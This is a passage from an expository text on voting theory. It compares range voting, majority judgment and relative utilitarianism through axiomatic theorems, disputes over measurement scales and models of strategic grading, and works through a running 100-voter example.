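Some Condorcet rules do satisfy reinforcement for whole rankings of the candidates. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the voters on the most pairwise comparisons. It gives A > B > C for the 100 voters and a tie among A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C for the nine newcomers. The two results have no ranking in common, so reinforcement doesn't apply when the groups merge. *Consistent ranking* derives variants of Smith's theorem on scoring rules and Young's later theorem on Kemeny's rule from a common set of axioms.

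### Pivato's theorem

*Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (Pivato, 2014) singles out range voting from other scoring rules by adding two conditions, one about how much a ballot can express and another about how much damage one ballot can do. The full list has six conditions, and the RangeVoting.org page *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting* defines most of them in plain language.

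Three of the axioms are familiar. *Anonymity* requires a rule to treat all voters alike, so a rule that lets the chair's ballot decide ties violates it. *Neutrality* requires a rule to treat all candidates alike. Myerson gives a scoring rule that violates neutrality, in which voters name one candidate but a vote for the second candidate counts √2 times as much as a vote for the first. *Reinforcement* requires a candidate who wins in two separate electorates to win when they are combined, so B, who won both the northern and southern districts of the 100-voter election, must also win the whole election.

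The fourth condition is *overwhelming majority*. Suppose 39 new voters join the 100 and give A 10 and the others 0. A beats B by 900 points to 898. With two copies of the original 100, B beats A by 1,796 to 1,410, and each further copy increases B's lead.

Myerson describes a rule that violates this condition. Each voter names a first and a second choice. The candidate with the most first places wins, and second places only break ties. If one voter names A and then C, and another names B and then A, A wins on second places. A million copies of these two voters also elect A, but one more ballot with B in first place makes B the winner.

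A rule *admits minority overrides* if a single voter can always change the result. The fifth condition forbids this. "Minority" here means one person, so the condition does not stop the 49 voters in the running example from outvoting the 51.

The sixth condition is *maximal expressiveness*. One rule is at least as expressive as another if it allows all of the other's ballots and gives the same results whenever voters use only those. With three candidates, a Borda ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points. Halving these gives the range ballot 1, 1/2, 0, and halving every ballot doesn't change the winner. Range voting also allows the ballot 1, 0.8, 0, which has no Borda equivalent, so it is more expressive.

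The same conversion works for any rule that satisfies the first five conditions:

1. The rule is a scoring rule, so each ballot gives every candidate a score.
2. Subtract the lowest score on each ballot from all the scores on that ballot. This takes the same amount from every candidate, so the winner doesn't change.
3. The scores now have a common upper limit. Without one, a voter could always find a ballot large enough to overturn the result.
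4. Divide all scores by this limit. Every ballot is now a list of grades in [0,1].

For example, if a rule gives 3, −1 and −2 points to a voter's first, second and third choices, the second step turns these into 5, 1 and 0. The fourth step turns those into 1, 1/5 and 0, which is a range ballot. Range voting therefore contains every rule that satisfies the other five conditions.

If we drop the ban on minority overrides, the third step fails and the most expressive rule is *formal utilitarian voting*, under which voters may write any number. In the 100-voter election, B leads A by 388 points. A newcomer who gives A 400 and the others 0 makes A win by 910 to 898. The rule still satisfies overwhelming majority, which lets the electorate grow while the newcomer's ballot stays fixed, because two copies of the 100 voters would outweigh that ballot. It violates the ban on overrides because the newcomer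 may choose any ballot once the electorate is fixed, and could change the doubled electorate's result by writing 800.

The theorem relies mainly on maximal expressiveness to single out range voting. Plurality voting satisfies the other five conditions, so accepting them gives no reason to prefer range voting over plurality. Maximal expressiveness is appealing if voters have finely graded opinions and want to report them. It is less appealing to Hillinger, who thinks three grades are enough for a general election. The condition also favours the continuous interval [0,1] over any printed ballot, because a ballot from 0 to 10 allows only some of the possible range ballots.

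Other axioms can lead to approval voting instead of range voting. *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* characterizes approval voting in a framework like Myerson's, without assuming what voters write on their ballots.

### What the theorem leaves open

Macé notes that Pivato's theorem determines the rule only up to an equivalence class. In Macé's framework, this class consists of all the additively separable rules on [0,1], including range voting.

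The earlier rule that elects A in the running example shows why. It rescales the grades to [0,1] and adds their fifteenth powers, so an 8 is worth only about 0.035, but voters who know the formula can still assign any score they want. If the 51 want B to receive 0.8 from each of them, they can write 9.85 instead of 8. This rule and range voting are equally expressive because they let voters assign exactly the same scores and differ only in the number voters write to give each score.

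This difference matters in a real election, since people who write 8 probably don't mean 0.035. Macé's contraction and symmetry axioms resolve it by fixing the value of each printed grade. Pivato's theorem does not assume that ballots contain grades at all, or that only a candidate's list of grades counts. Pivato thus gives reasons for adding up bounded scores, and Macé gives reasons for using the grades themselves as the scores.

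Balinski and Laraki, who devised majority judgment, also proved a theorem of this kind in 2011. In their model, voters grade candidates on a given scale, and the rule has to rank any two candidates. They call reinforcement *join-consistency* and, according to Macé, show that it leads to *lexicographic point-summing methods*. Such a method gives each grade a value and adds up each candidate's values. If two candidates tie, it may add up a second set of values, then a third, and so on. For example, a rule could compare total grades first and break ties by the number of 10s.

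Leximin belongs to this family when the list of grades is finite, because it amounts to comparing the numbers of bottom grades first, then the numbers of grades one step up, and so on. For a fixed number of voters it reduces to a single sum, as the previous section showed, but no single set of values works for every number of voters. Suppose the grades are 0, 1 and 2, and every voter gives *x* a 2 and *y* a 1. However many voters there are, adding one who gives *x* a 0 and *y* a 1 makes *y* win. The overwhelming majority condition rules this out, so leximin fails Pivato's conditions even though it satisfies join-consistency.

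Like Pivato's theorem, join-consistency does not determine how much each grade is worth. The median can't be written as a sum of this kind, so supporters of majority judgment have to accept that a candidate can win each of two districts and lose when the districts merge.

### Relative utilitarianism and choices between lotteries

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gives axioms for a close relative of range voting that uses each voter's preferences over *lotteries*, which are gambles with the candidates as prizes, instead of grades. Suppose a voter likes A best and C least, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. On a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, B is then worth 0.8. Relative utilitarianism adds these numbers across voters.

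If the grades in the running example match the voters' choices between gambles, the totals are 51 for A, 89.8 for B and 24.5 for C. These are the range voting totals divided by 10, because all 100 voters already use the whole scale.

The axioms are weakened versions of Arrow's, and relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies them all. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that requires society to ignore changes in the strength of people's preferences. Their paper opens with a quoted argument that independence must be dropped if comparisons between people rest on the strength of their preferences, because we can tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by bringing in other options.

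The remaining form of independence applies only to *redundant* candidates, those whom every voter considers equivalent to the same lottery over the others. Suppose all 100 voters regard a new candidate, D, as exactly as good as a coin toss between B and C. The 51 would grade D at 4 on the scale from 0 to 10, and the 49 would grade D at 7.5. A coin toss can't be better or worse than both of its prizes, so D never changes the top or bottom of anyone's scale, and the other candidates' grades stay the same. C is not redundant, because the 51 think C is worse than both A and B. As the earlier example of rescaling showed, A wins instead of B if C withdraws.

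Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They begin with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if society chooses consistently between lotteries and never goes against a unanimous preference, its utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights can still depend on what people prefer. For instance, a planner might give less weight to people with "bad taste" or extra weight to someone with unusual views.

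Three more axioms remove this freedom. *Separability* requires the relative weight of two people to depend only on their own preferences, which rules out extra weight for unusual views. *Invariance* requires weights to stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. Börgers and Choo show that under these two axioms, each person's weight is the same whatever that person prefers. *Anonymity* then makes everyone's weight equal.

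Börgers and Choo's theorem applies only when there are at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and no two people with the same preferences. The running example would need over 600 candidates instead of three, and no voting blocs. Börgers and Choo defend the large number of options by noting that there are probably many more possible income tax codes than American citizens. This requirement is reasonable for choosing a tax code, but it makes the theorem a poor argument for using the rule in an election.

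Dhillon and Mertens use a very weak monotonicity condition and continuity instead of the separability axiom. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others have the same preferences. Their definition of continuity has to be intricate because relative utilitarianism fails simpler versions. Börgers and Choo give an example with two people and three options. One person's utilities are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1. The sums are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1. For every positive ε, however small, society prefers the middle option and has the same preferences over lotteries, but at ε = 0 it is indifferent among all lotteries.

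Choices between lotteries also contain less information than grades on a shared scale. Suppose the 49 voters in the running example give B 2, C 1 and A 0, instead of 10, 5 and 0, while the 51 keep their grades. Under range voting, A now wins by 510 points to 506, because the 49 have reported only a mild preference. But they would still make the same choices between lotteries, since C remains halfway between their best and worst candidates. Relative utilitarianism therefore gives them the same weight as before, and B still wins by 89.8 to 51.

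## Whether grades from different voters can be added

The theorems in the last two sections use the numbers on the ballots as they stand. In the 100-voter election, B wins because ten-point gaps on 49 ballots outweigh two-point gaps on the other 51. That comparison reflects the voters' opinions only if a point means roughly the same on every ballot. Theorists disagree about whether it does, and some argue that it doesn't have to.

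### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theorists classify scales by how far we can change the numbers without changing what they record. An *ordinal* scale records only order. An *interval* scale also records how the differences compare in size, and a *ratio* scale has a natural zero as well. In *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting*, Hillinger (2004) gives the example that converting metres to feet takes only multiplication, while converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also requires shifting the zero point.

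A statement is *meaningful*, in the technical sense, if it stays true under every change that the scale allows. Here are two statements about the running example:

| Scale | Allowed changes to a grade *g* | "B's mean is higher than A's" | "B's mean is 1.76 times A's" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Can become false | Can become false |
| Interval | *a* + *bg*, with *b* positive | Stays true | Can become false |
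| Ratio | *bg*, with *b* positive | Stays true | Stays true |

On Smith's scale from −1 to 1, for instance, B's mean is 0.796 and A's is 0.02, so B's is about 40 times A's. Range voting uses only the order of the means, so an interval scale is enough.

Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, deny that the grades on ballots form even an interval scale, on which a step has the same significance wherever it occurs. Diving judges mark in half-points from 0 to 10, and going from 9 to 9½ is much harder and rarer than going from 4½ to 5. Balinski and Laraki conclude that averaging such marks is meaningless. Danish schools chose the unevenly spaced marks 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0, believing that these did form an interval scale.

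The rarity of a grade doesn't show whether the steps between grades are equal, though. Few people are two metres tall, yet the centimetre from 199 to 200 is as long as the one from 169 to 170. To show either that the steps are equal or that they are unequal, we would need a separate way to measure merit, and nobody has one for political candidates.

Sometimes the spacing between grades makes no difference. One candidate's grades *dominate* another's if, for every grade on the scale, at least as many voters gave the first candidate that grade or better, and for some grade more voters did. The dominating candidate has the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the grades in order. If neither candidate dominates and they didn't receive the same number of each grade, each has the higher mean under some such numbering. In the running example, A has more 10s than B (51 to 49), but B has more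 grades of 8 or better (100 to 51), so neither dominates.

Domination is common in practice. Balinski and Laraki find it in 50 of the 66 pairs of candidates in an experiment during the French presidential election of 2007, and in 34 of the 45 pairs in a poll before the 2012 election. They report these counts for another purpose, but the counts weaken their objection to averaging, because in these pairs the choice of numbers for the grades can't affect which candidate has the higher mean.

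The order of the remaining pairs depends on how many points each grade is worth, and these pairs may include the one that matters most. In the 2012 poll, which used seven grades from Outstanding down to To Reject, François Hollande received more grades of Very Good or better than François Bayrou (45% to 34%), but Bayrou received more grades of Good or better (59% to 57%). If each step between adjacent grades is worth one point, Hollande has the higher mean, 3.00 to 2.79. Bayrou has the higher mean if each of the three lowest steps is worth more than about 2.3 times as much as each of the three highest.

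### When each voter has a separate scale

Uneven spacing is a problem even if all voters share one scale. Utilities add another problem, because each person may have a private unit. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen considered procedures that use each person's *cardinal* utilities, which show how the gaps between options compare for that person. Cardinal utilities contain more information than Arrow's orderings, but Sen still ruled out comparisons between people. He required the social ranking to stay the same whenever anyone's utilities *u* were replaced by *a* + *bu*, with *b* positive and *a* and *b* chosen separately for each person.

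Sen proved that no procedure for combining people's utilities satisfies Arrow's conditions if the utilities are not comparable between people and there are more than two options and finitely many people. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) summarises the result as Arrow's theorem emerging again unless the utilities are comparable.

The proof starts from independence, which lets society's ranking of A and B depend only on each person's utilities for those two. Suppose someone's utilities for A and B are 10 and 8. Multiplying by 5 and subtracting 40 turns them into 10 and 0, and other choices of *a* and *b* give any other pair of numbers in which A's is higher. The procedure therefore can't use the size of the gap, only which of the two the person prefers, and an ordering already contains that information.

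In the running example, suppose the grades are utilities and we multiply only those of the 51 voters by five. This has the same effect as counting their ballots five times, which is enough to make A win. Yet each voter still has the same preferences, even over lotteries. Without a way to compare different people's utilities, we can't say which set of numbers is right.

Adding utilities requires voters to share a unit, at least approximately, but not a zero. A overtakes B only if a unit on the ballots of the 51 is worth more than 490/102, or about 4.8, units on the ballots of the 49. Felsenthal's five-voter example, where one voter's 7 points outweighed the other four's combined 6, requires a much closer match, because *x* wins if the four voters' unit is worth more than 7/6 of the fifth voter's. A rough comparison between people can support B's victory over A, but hardly *y*'s victory over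 *x*.

### Grades as utilities and grades as points

On the welfare view, grades estimate utility, and we can compare them between people well enough to add them. Harsanyi supported adding utilities with a thought experiment in which you choose for a society without knowing which member you will be. You have an equal chance of being each member, with that person's tastes, so your expected utility is the average utility of all the members.

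Hillinger adapts this argument to voting. Selfish delegates at a constitutional convention must choose a voting rule for elections whose candidates they don't yet know. Each delegate assumes that any ballot in a future election is equally likely to express their own preferences. In the running example, a delegate would have a 51% chance of giving 10 to A and 8 to B, and a 49% chance of giving 0 to A and 10 to B. The expected grades are 5.10 for A and 8.98 for B, the same as the means, so the delegate would want the rule that elects B. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, the delegates don't have to adopt other people's tastes, but the argument then has to assume that members of a society have similar tastes and values.

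Neither version proves that grades from different voters are comparable. Hillinger makes it a separate condition that the scores can be read as the voters' utilities, and the delegates' calculation depends on this condition. If a delegate learned that some voters give a 10 for mild relief and others only for delight, the delegate would no longer want a plain average.

Arrow rejected comparisons of utility between people because utility can be observed only through behaviour, and any increasing function of a person's utilities explains the same choices equally well. Hillinger replies that economists can explain shopping without cardinal utility, but it doesn't follow that voting should do without it. Hillinger also argues that nobody can avoid comparing people's gains and losses, because every decision that isn't unanimous has losers and so implies that the gains outweigh the losses. This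 goes too far, because a committee that decides by majority may only be giving its members an equal say, without any opinion about whose gain is larger.

Macé's characterization for grades in [0,1] is mathematically close to the welfare view. Macé compares the two axioms that fix the value of each grade to Eric Maskin's 1978 derivation of utilitarianism. But this similarity doesn't show that grades are utilities, because Macé's axioms concern only the numbers on the ballots.

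Someone who doubts that grades measure welfare can still add them as points. On this formal view, a 7 means only that the counters add seven to a candidate's total, so the objection about interval scales no longer applies. A football league adds up goals without assuming that every goal took the same skill, and the teams know in advance what a goal is worth. Balinski and Laraki give this formal description of range voting as a criticism. It fits Smith's definition of a ballot as a point in a cube, although Smith's arguments for the rule appeal to utility.

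The formal view also fits Pivato's theorem, which leaves open how much each printed grade counts. But if the totals are only points, B's 898 points show that B won under the rules, not that B is better for the voters. The defence of B against the majority's favourite relies on strength of preference, so it would then have no support.

### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki reject both views. They think grades are words in a common language, with an order but no fixed distances between them. They also think a grade is not a utility, since a judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits.

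Balinski and Laraki's political example is the French presidential election of 2002. For left-wing voters, a victory for the conservative Jacques Chirac was the worst outcome against the socialist Lionel Jospin and the best against Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right, so its utility depended entirely on his opponent. They expect that most of these voters would have graded Chirac Fair or Poor in either case.

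If only the order of the grades matters, relabelling them in the same order shouldn't change the winner. A monotone rule that passes this test has to compare candidates by the grade at some fixed position in their sorted lists. If those grades are equal, it goes on to a second position, and so on. Leximin does this from the bottom of the list. Majority judgment starts in the middle:

1. Sort each candidate's grades from highest to lowest.
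2. Take the middle grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of voters is even. This is the candidate's *majority-grade*.
3. Elect the candidate with the highest majority-grade.
4. If several candidates share it, remove one copy of that grade from each of their lists and repeat steps 2 and 3 for these candidates.

Only candidates with identical lists of grades stay tied. In 2015 a jury of six at the Université Paris-Dauphine used the method to rank students for fellowships. One student had one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good. Another had two Excellents, two Very Goods, one Good and one Passable. Both had the majority-grade Very Good, and still did after one Very Good was removed from each list. After a second was removed, the lower middle grade was Very Good for the first student and Good for the second, so the first ranked higher.

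With many voters, there is a shortcut for breaking a tie between candidates with the same majority-grade. In the 2012 poll, Hollande and Bayrou both had the majority-grade Good. Hollande had 45.05% of grades above Good and 43.28% below it, while Bayrou had 34.06% above and 40.71% below. The largest of these four percentages decides the winner. Hollande wins because the largest is his share of grades above Good.

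Under majority judgment, renumbering the grades without changing their order can't change the winner, but merging neighbouring grades can, so the result depends on how the organisers divide the scale into grades. In the running example, A wins with a majority-grade of 10 to B's 8. If the ballot had a single top grade in place of 8, 9 and 10, A would have 51 top grades and B would have 100. Both would have the top grade as their majority-grade, and the tie-break would elect B. Balinski and Laraki prove that under any rule meeting their axioms, such mergers can change the winner unless one candidate dominates the other.

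Many other rules also ignore the numbers, so Balinski and Laraki need a further reason to start from the middle grade. One reason concerns *polarised* pairs of candidates. A pair is polarised if no voter grades both candidates higher than some other voter does. They argue that no consensus is possible on such pairs and that majority rule is appropriate. They prove that, leaving ties aside and assuming enough grades to express every preference, majority judgment is the only rule that meets their axioms and always agrees with majority rule on polarised pairs.

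A and B are polarised in the running example, because the 51 voters who grade A higher than the other 49 do also grade B lower, at 8 instead of 10. Majority judgment therefore has to elect A, the majority's choice. But all 100 voters give B at least 8 out of 10, which looks very much like a consensus. The definition of polarisation takes no account of how far apart the opposed grades are, and a utilitarian would say that this is why electing A is a mistake.

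### Two centres for the same ballots

Balinski and Laraki (2015), in *Majority Measures*, treat the mean and the median as two ways to sum up an electorate's opinion of a single candidate. Aubin and colleagues extend the comparison to whole ballots with their *deepest voting* framework. It looks for the point most central to the ballots, which represents an imaginary typical voter, and that voter's favourite wins.

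In the running example, 51 ballots lie at (10, 8, 0) and 49 at (0, 10, 5). One way to define the centre is to minimise the sum of the squared differences from the ballots in each coordinate. For A's coordinate *m*, this sum is

51(10 − *m*)² + 49*m*²

which is smallest at *m* = 5.1. The other two coordinates work the same way, and the centre is the mean, (5.10, 8.98, 2.45). If we add the plain differences instead of their squares, the sum for A is

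51(10 − *m*) + 49*m* = 510 − 2*m*

which is smallest at *m* = 10. This centre is the median, (10, 8, 0).

The median's typical voter is a member of the larger group, and would be the same person however strongly the other 49 felt about A, while the mean's typical voter has an opinion between those of the groups, which no actual voter holds. The median can also produce grades that no mixture of the ballots would. If each of three voters gives a positive grade to a different candidate and 0 to the other two, the median centre gives every candidate 0.

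Statisticians often prefer the median because extreme values affect it less. They measure this with the *breakdown point*, roughly the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate useless. Aubin and colleagues give it as 1/2 for the median and 1/*n* for the mean. The median's advantage is less clear for grades, which have a fixed range. In the running example, one voter can move a candidate's mean by at most a tenth of a point. But if one of the 51 voters who gave A a 10 gave a 0 instead, A would have 50 zeros, and A's lower median would drop from 10 to 0. Aubin and colleagues use the upper of the two middle grades, which would stay at 10. Such jumps happen when a candidate's grades split almost evenly into two distant groups, as A's do.

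### Indifferent voters and unwelcome ballots

Under majority judgment, a voter who is indifferent between two candidates can decide which of them wins. Macé gives an example with three voters and seven grades: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor, Very Poor and To Reject.

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Good | Very Good |
| Voter 2 | Poor | Very Poor |
| Voter 3, in one case | Excellent | Excellent |
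| Voter 3, in the other case | To Reject | To Reject |

If voter 3 grades both candidates Excellent, the medians are Good for *x* and Very Good for *y*, so *y* wins. If voter 3 rejects both, the medians are Poor for *x* and Very Poor for *y*, so *x* wins. Under range voting, voter 3's grades would not affect which of the two wins.

Balinski and Laraki suggest that a voter who gives two candidates the same grade may mainly want both to end up with that grade. If so, voter 3 is helping to measure each candidate, and grading both severely shifts the comparison to the lower grades, where *x* does better. This makes sense if the vote is meant to give each candidate a fair mark, but it is less convincing if the vote is meant to choose between them, because voter 3 has no preference between them.

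The median's failure of participation is harder to defend. In the earlier four-voter example, a newcomer who gave A 1 and B 2 made A win instead of B. Balinski and Laraki reply that every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can fail in the same way, as Hervé Moulin proved in 1988. They concede that point-summing methods, which include range voting, are the only grade-based rules that never fail this way, but reject them for needing an interval scale and being open to manipulation. They also argue that the failure is less likely than an exact tie under majority rule and has little practical importance.

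Moulin's theorem is a good answer to supporters of Condorcet rules, but not to supporters of range voting, because range voting isn't a Condorcet rule. The claim about rarity is plausible for a single voter in a large electorate, who almost never changes the result under any rule, but it is weaker for groups. If a million people cast each of the four ballots in the example, the medians stay the same, and the million who prefer B would get A if they voted and B if they stayed at home.

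### Strict and lenient graders

A common language is useful only if people use its words in the same way. Morreau studies graders whose *thresholds* differ, so that one person calls Good what another, with the same opinion of it, calls Fair. Suppose two referees privately rate paper *x* at 70 and 40 out of 100 and paper *y* at 50 and 65, but the form allows only Pass or Fail. The result then depends on their thresholds, even if their opinions of the papers stay the same. If both referees pass papers rated 60 or higher, each paper gets one pass. If the first referee's threshold drops to 45, *y* wins by two passes to one. If instead the second referee's threshold rises to 70, *x* wins by one pass to none.

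Morreau makes the link to Arrow's theorem by adapting the framework that Arrow and Sen used. The reasoning behind Sen's result suggests why the framework fits. If we know nothing about people's thresholds and want a verdict that doesn't depend on them, we can learn little more from a person's grades than how that person ranks the candidates.

Balinski and Laraki answer that other ballots are worse. Two voters who rank a candidate first may think that candidate excellent or merely the least bad, whereas two voters who write Excellent are much closer in their opinion. They recommend that the ballot ask a precise question, such as what kind of president each candidate would be, and they note that the share of each grade was about the same in three precincts of the 2007 experiment. This doesn't show that individuals share thresholds, because each precinct may contain the same mixture of strict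 and lenient voters. Balinski and Laraki also say that any remaining differences deserve respect as the voters' democratic right. That may be so, but they thereby concede that voters don't entirely share a common language.

Differing thresholds can affect the median more than the mean. Suppose one of the 51 voters who prefer A in the running example is strict and gives A 7 and B 5 instead of 10 and 8. This voter still prefers A by two points, so B's lead under range voting remains 388. But A's lower median drops from 10 to 7, because 49 voters gave A 0 and the strict voter's 7 is the next lowest grade. B's lower median stays at 8, so majority judgment elects B instead of A.

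Range voting uses the mean, so it needs voters to agree on how much a step between grades is worth. This requirement is why A won earlier when the 49 voters used only the grades from 0 to 2. It doesn't matter if some voters grade every candidate a few points lower than others would. Majority judgment uses the median, so it can work with an ordinal scale and doesn't need voters to agree on the distances between grades, but they must still agree on where each grade begins.

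Grades alone don't show whether voters disagree about a candidate or about what the grades mean. At a wine tasting in Paris in 1976, eleven experts gave one wine grades ranging from 2 to 17 out of 20. They may have had very different opinions of the wine, or different ideas of what a 10 stands for.

Morreau defends collective grading with a jury theorem, described in the abstract of a talk for the Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium. Morreau finds that, under realistic assumptions, groups that decide by collective grades can reach the right decision where ignorance and prejudice would lead a majority vote to the wrong one. The theorem applies to decisions that have a right answer, so it is less useful when two voters agree on all the facts about a candidate but give opposite grades because they want different policies.

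## How strategic voters grade candidates

In the running example, the 51 voters who prefer A have a reason to grade dishonestly, since A wins if they all cut B's grade from 8 to 0. The other 49 can't counter this by changing their own grades, because they already give B the top grade and A the bottom one.

The plan works only if at least 49 of the 51 voters lower B's grade, but a single voter can decide a close election. If 48 voters have already lowered B's grade, the 49th to do so makes A win by 510 to 506.

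### No ballot is best in every situation

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under almost every voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* applies to rules that use voters' rankings to pick one winner without chance, when at least three candidates can win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those candidates always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

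Gibbard's 1973 paper includes a theorem that covers any kind of ballot, including grades. If at least three candidates can win, chance plays no part and no voter is a dictator, then some voter with some preferences has no ballot that is best regardless of how the others vote. Range voting is therefore not exempt, although Smith reads Gibbard's result as limited to rankings.

Suppose one of the 51 voters likes A best, then B, then C. If the other ballots leave A and B tied and C far behind, this voter should give B a 0. If they leave B and C tied and A far behind, the voter should give B a 10. No grade for B is best in both cases, so the voter has to guess how the others will vote. With only two candidates, the voter doesn't have to guess, because it is always best to give the preferred candidate the top grade and the other the bottom grade.

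Rules that use chance can avoid the problem. Smith describes two that Gibbard found. Officials could draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, which in the running example gives A a 51% chance of winning and B a 49% chance. Or they could draw two candidates at random and elect the one more voters prefer, which elects A two times out of three and B otherwise. Gibbard thought both rules leave too much to chance.

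### Why extreme grades are enough

In a large election, a ballot matters only if two candidates are almost level at the top. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the chance that one extra point of difference between *x* and *y* changes which of them wins. A voter with utilities *u* who gives the grades *g* then gains, compared with staying at home, the sum over all pairs of candidates of

*p*(*x*, *y*) × [*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)] × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]

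If we collect everything that multiplies *g*(*x*), we get

*k*(*x*) = sum over all rivals *y* of *p*(*x*, *y*) × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]

which contains no grades at all. The gain is therefore linear in each grade. If *k*(*x*) is positive, the voter should give *x* the top grade, and if it is negative, the bottom grade. If it is zero, every grade is equally good. A middle grade is never better than both extremes.

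Suppose a voter knows nothing about the race and considers every tie equally likely, with chance *p*. With *m* candidates, *k*(*x*) becomes *pm* times the difference between *u*(*x*) and the average utility of all the candidates. The voter should give the top grade to every candidate whose utility is above this average and the bottom grade to the rest.

If the grades in the running example are also the voters' utilities, this advice helps B. The average for the 51 voters is 6, so they raise B from 8 to 10, and B gets 1,000 points to A's 510. The 51 need some information about the race before they have a reason to cut B's grade. For them,

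*k*(B) = −2*p*(A, B) + 8*p*(B, C)

so they should give B a 0 only if a tie between A and B is more than four times as likely as a tie between B and C.

### Favourites, polls and the order of the grades

A voter never loses by giving their favourite candidate the top grade, because raising that grade can only change the winner to the favourite. Likewise, a voter never loses by giving their least-liked candidate the bottom grade.

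With three candidates, these two facts are enough to keep the grades in the voter's order of preference, because the remaining grade can't be above the top or below the bottom. A strategic voter may hide a preference by giving two candidates the same grade but never has to reverse one. Under the Borda count, a strategic voter may have to reverse a preference. Smith points out that a Borda voter who wants to have the most effect on the contest between two frontrunners gives one 2 points and the other 0. The third candidate then gets 1 point, whether the voter loves or hates that candidate.

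With four or more candidates, a strategic voter's grades can depart from their order of preference. In Smith's model, voters see a poll of a random sample and treat it as accurate apart from a bell-shaped error. When the electorate is very large, a tie between the two frontrunners is far more likely than any other tie, so voters grade those two first and then grade the others in order of their chances. Smith argues that if the errors are independent and equally large for every candidate, a weaker candidate is equally likely to tie with each of the stronger ones. The voter should therefore compare how much they like each new candidate with how much they like the stronger candidates on average.

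Here is the calculation for a voter with utilities 0, 9, 100 and 11 for candidates P, Q, R and S, listed from the likeliest winner to the least likely:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 9 | 100 | 11 |
| Compared with | Q's 9 | P's 0 | 4.5, the average of P and Q | 36.3, the average of P, Q and R |
| Grade | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The voter prefers S to Q but gives S the bottom grade and Q the top one. Q only had to be better than P, but S had to be better than the average, which R had already raised.

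Such ballots can hide even a unanimous preference. Smith constructs an election with six candidates in which every voter prefers one of the losers to the winner, yet 75% of voters give the winner the top grade and only 25% give it to that loser. One group values the two frontrunners at about 2, the loser at 1, a hated candidate at −15 and the winner at −1. The loser's 1 is below the frontrunners' average, so the loser doesn't get the top grade from this group. But the hated candidate lowers the next average to about −2.5, so the winner's −1 is above it and the winner does get the top grade. Range voting still satisfies strong Pareto for the grades on the ballots, but those grades no longer show what the voters think.

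### Smith's uniqueness theorem

Smith considers range voting the best in a wide class of additive systems because strategic voters can still show support for a favourite with no chance of winning. In these systems, each voter picks a list of numbers, one for each candidate, from a fixed set of allowed lists. The counters add the lists, and the candidate with the largest total wins. The set must be *compact*, meaning bounded and including its boundary. Every rearrangement of an allowed list must also be allowed, so that the system treats the candidates alike. Plurality voting, approval voting, the Borda count and range voting all belong to the class, but instant-runoff voting and the Condorcet rules don't.

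In the proof, a strategic voter first makes the gap between the two frontrunners' grades as large as possible. If only one allowed list of grades has that gap, the voter's opinions of the other candidates can't affect the ballot. The voter has a choice only if the set of allowed lists is flat there, so that many lists share the largest gap. The same reasoning applies to the next most likely tie, and to the one after that.

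So every boundary that matters must limit the difference between two candidates' numbers. Since the set treats candidates alike, the limit is the same for every pair. If the limit is 2, the voter may submit any list in which no two numbers differ by more than 2. Adding a constant to a list doesn't affect who wins, so we can shift each list until all its numbers lie between −1 and 1. The result is the cube of ballots that defines range voting.

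The full theorem holds in the limit of infinitely many voters, with a fixed number of candidates and bounded utilities. It requires that strategic voters can always report independent, continuously varying opinions about enough pairs of candidates, roughly half as many pairs as there are candidates. It also requires at least one of the following:

- The set of ballots is as large as the limit on differences allows.
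- The set contains every average of two allowed ballots, and a strategic voter can always give a favourite the highest number.
- Honest voters can submit their utilities, rescaled to fill the scale.

Apart from shifts and changes of scale, the cube is the only set that qualifies.

The theorem is a weak argument for range voting over approval voting if everyone is strategic. Smith advises strategic voters to use only the corners of the cube, which are the approval ballots. Approval voting fails the theorem's conditions because it lacks the ballots in between, but only voters who don't follow this advice would use those ballots.

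The proof also depends on the limit of infinitely many voters, which lets a voter ignore every tie except the most likely one. Smith calculates that if a million people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of choosing one of two candidates, the chance that one more vote matters is about 10⁻⁹⁰. If nobody knows the level of support, and every level from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance is about one in a million. Real voters are somewhere in between. If they are uncertain enough about the polls, they can't ignore the less likely ties, and the proof no longer applies.

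### When middle grades change nothing

If strategic voters use only the top and bottom grades, adding more grades to an approval ballot may be pointless. In *Preference intensity representation*, Nuñez and Laslier (2014) prove that the extra grades are pointless in large elections, using a model that Myerson and Robert Weber published in 1993.

In this model, voters' beliefs about ties must fit the expected result. If they expect *x* to score higher than *y*, they must believe that a tie between *x* and any third candidate is much more likely than a tie between *y* and that candidate. An *equilibrium* is a set of ballots in which each voter's ballot is best for that voter, given beliefs that fit the scores the ballots produce.

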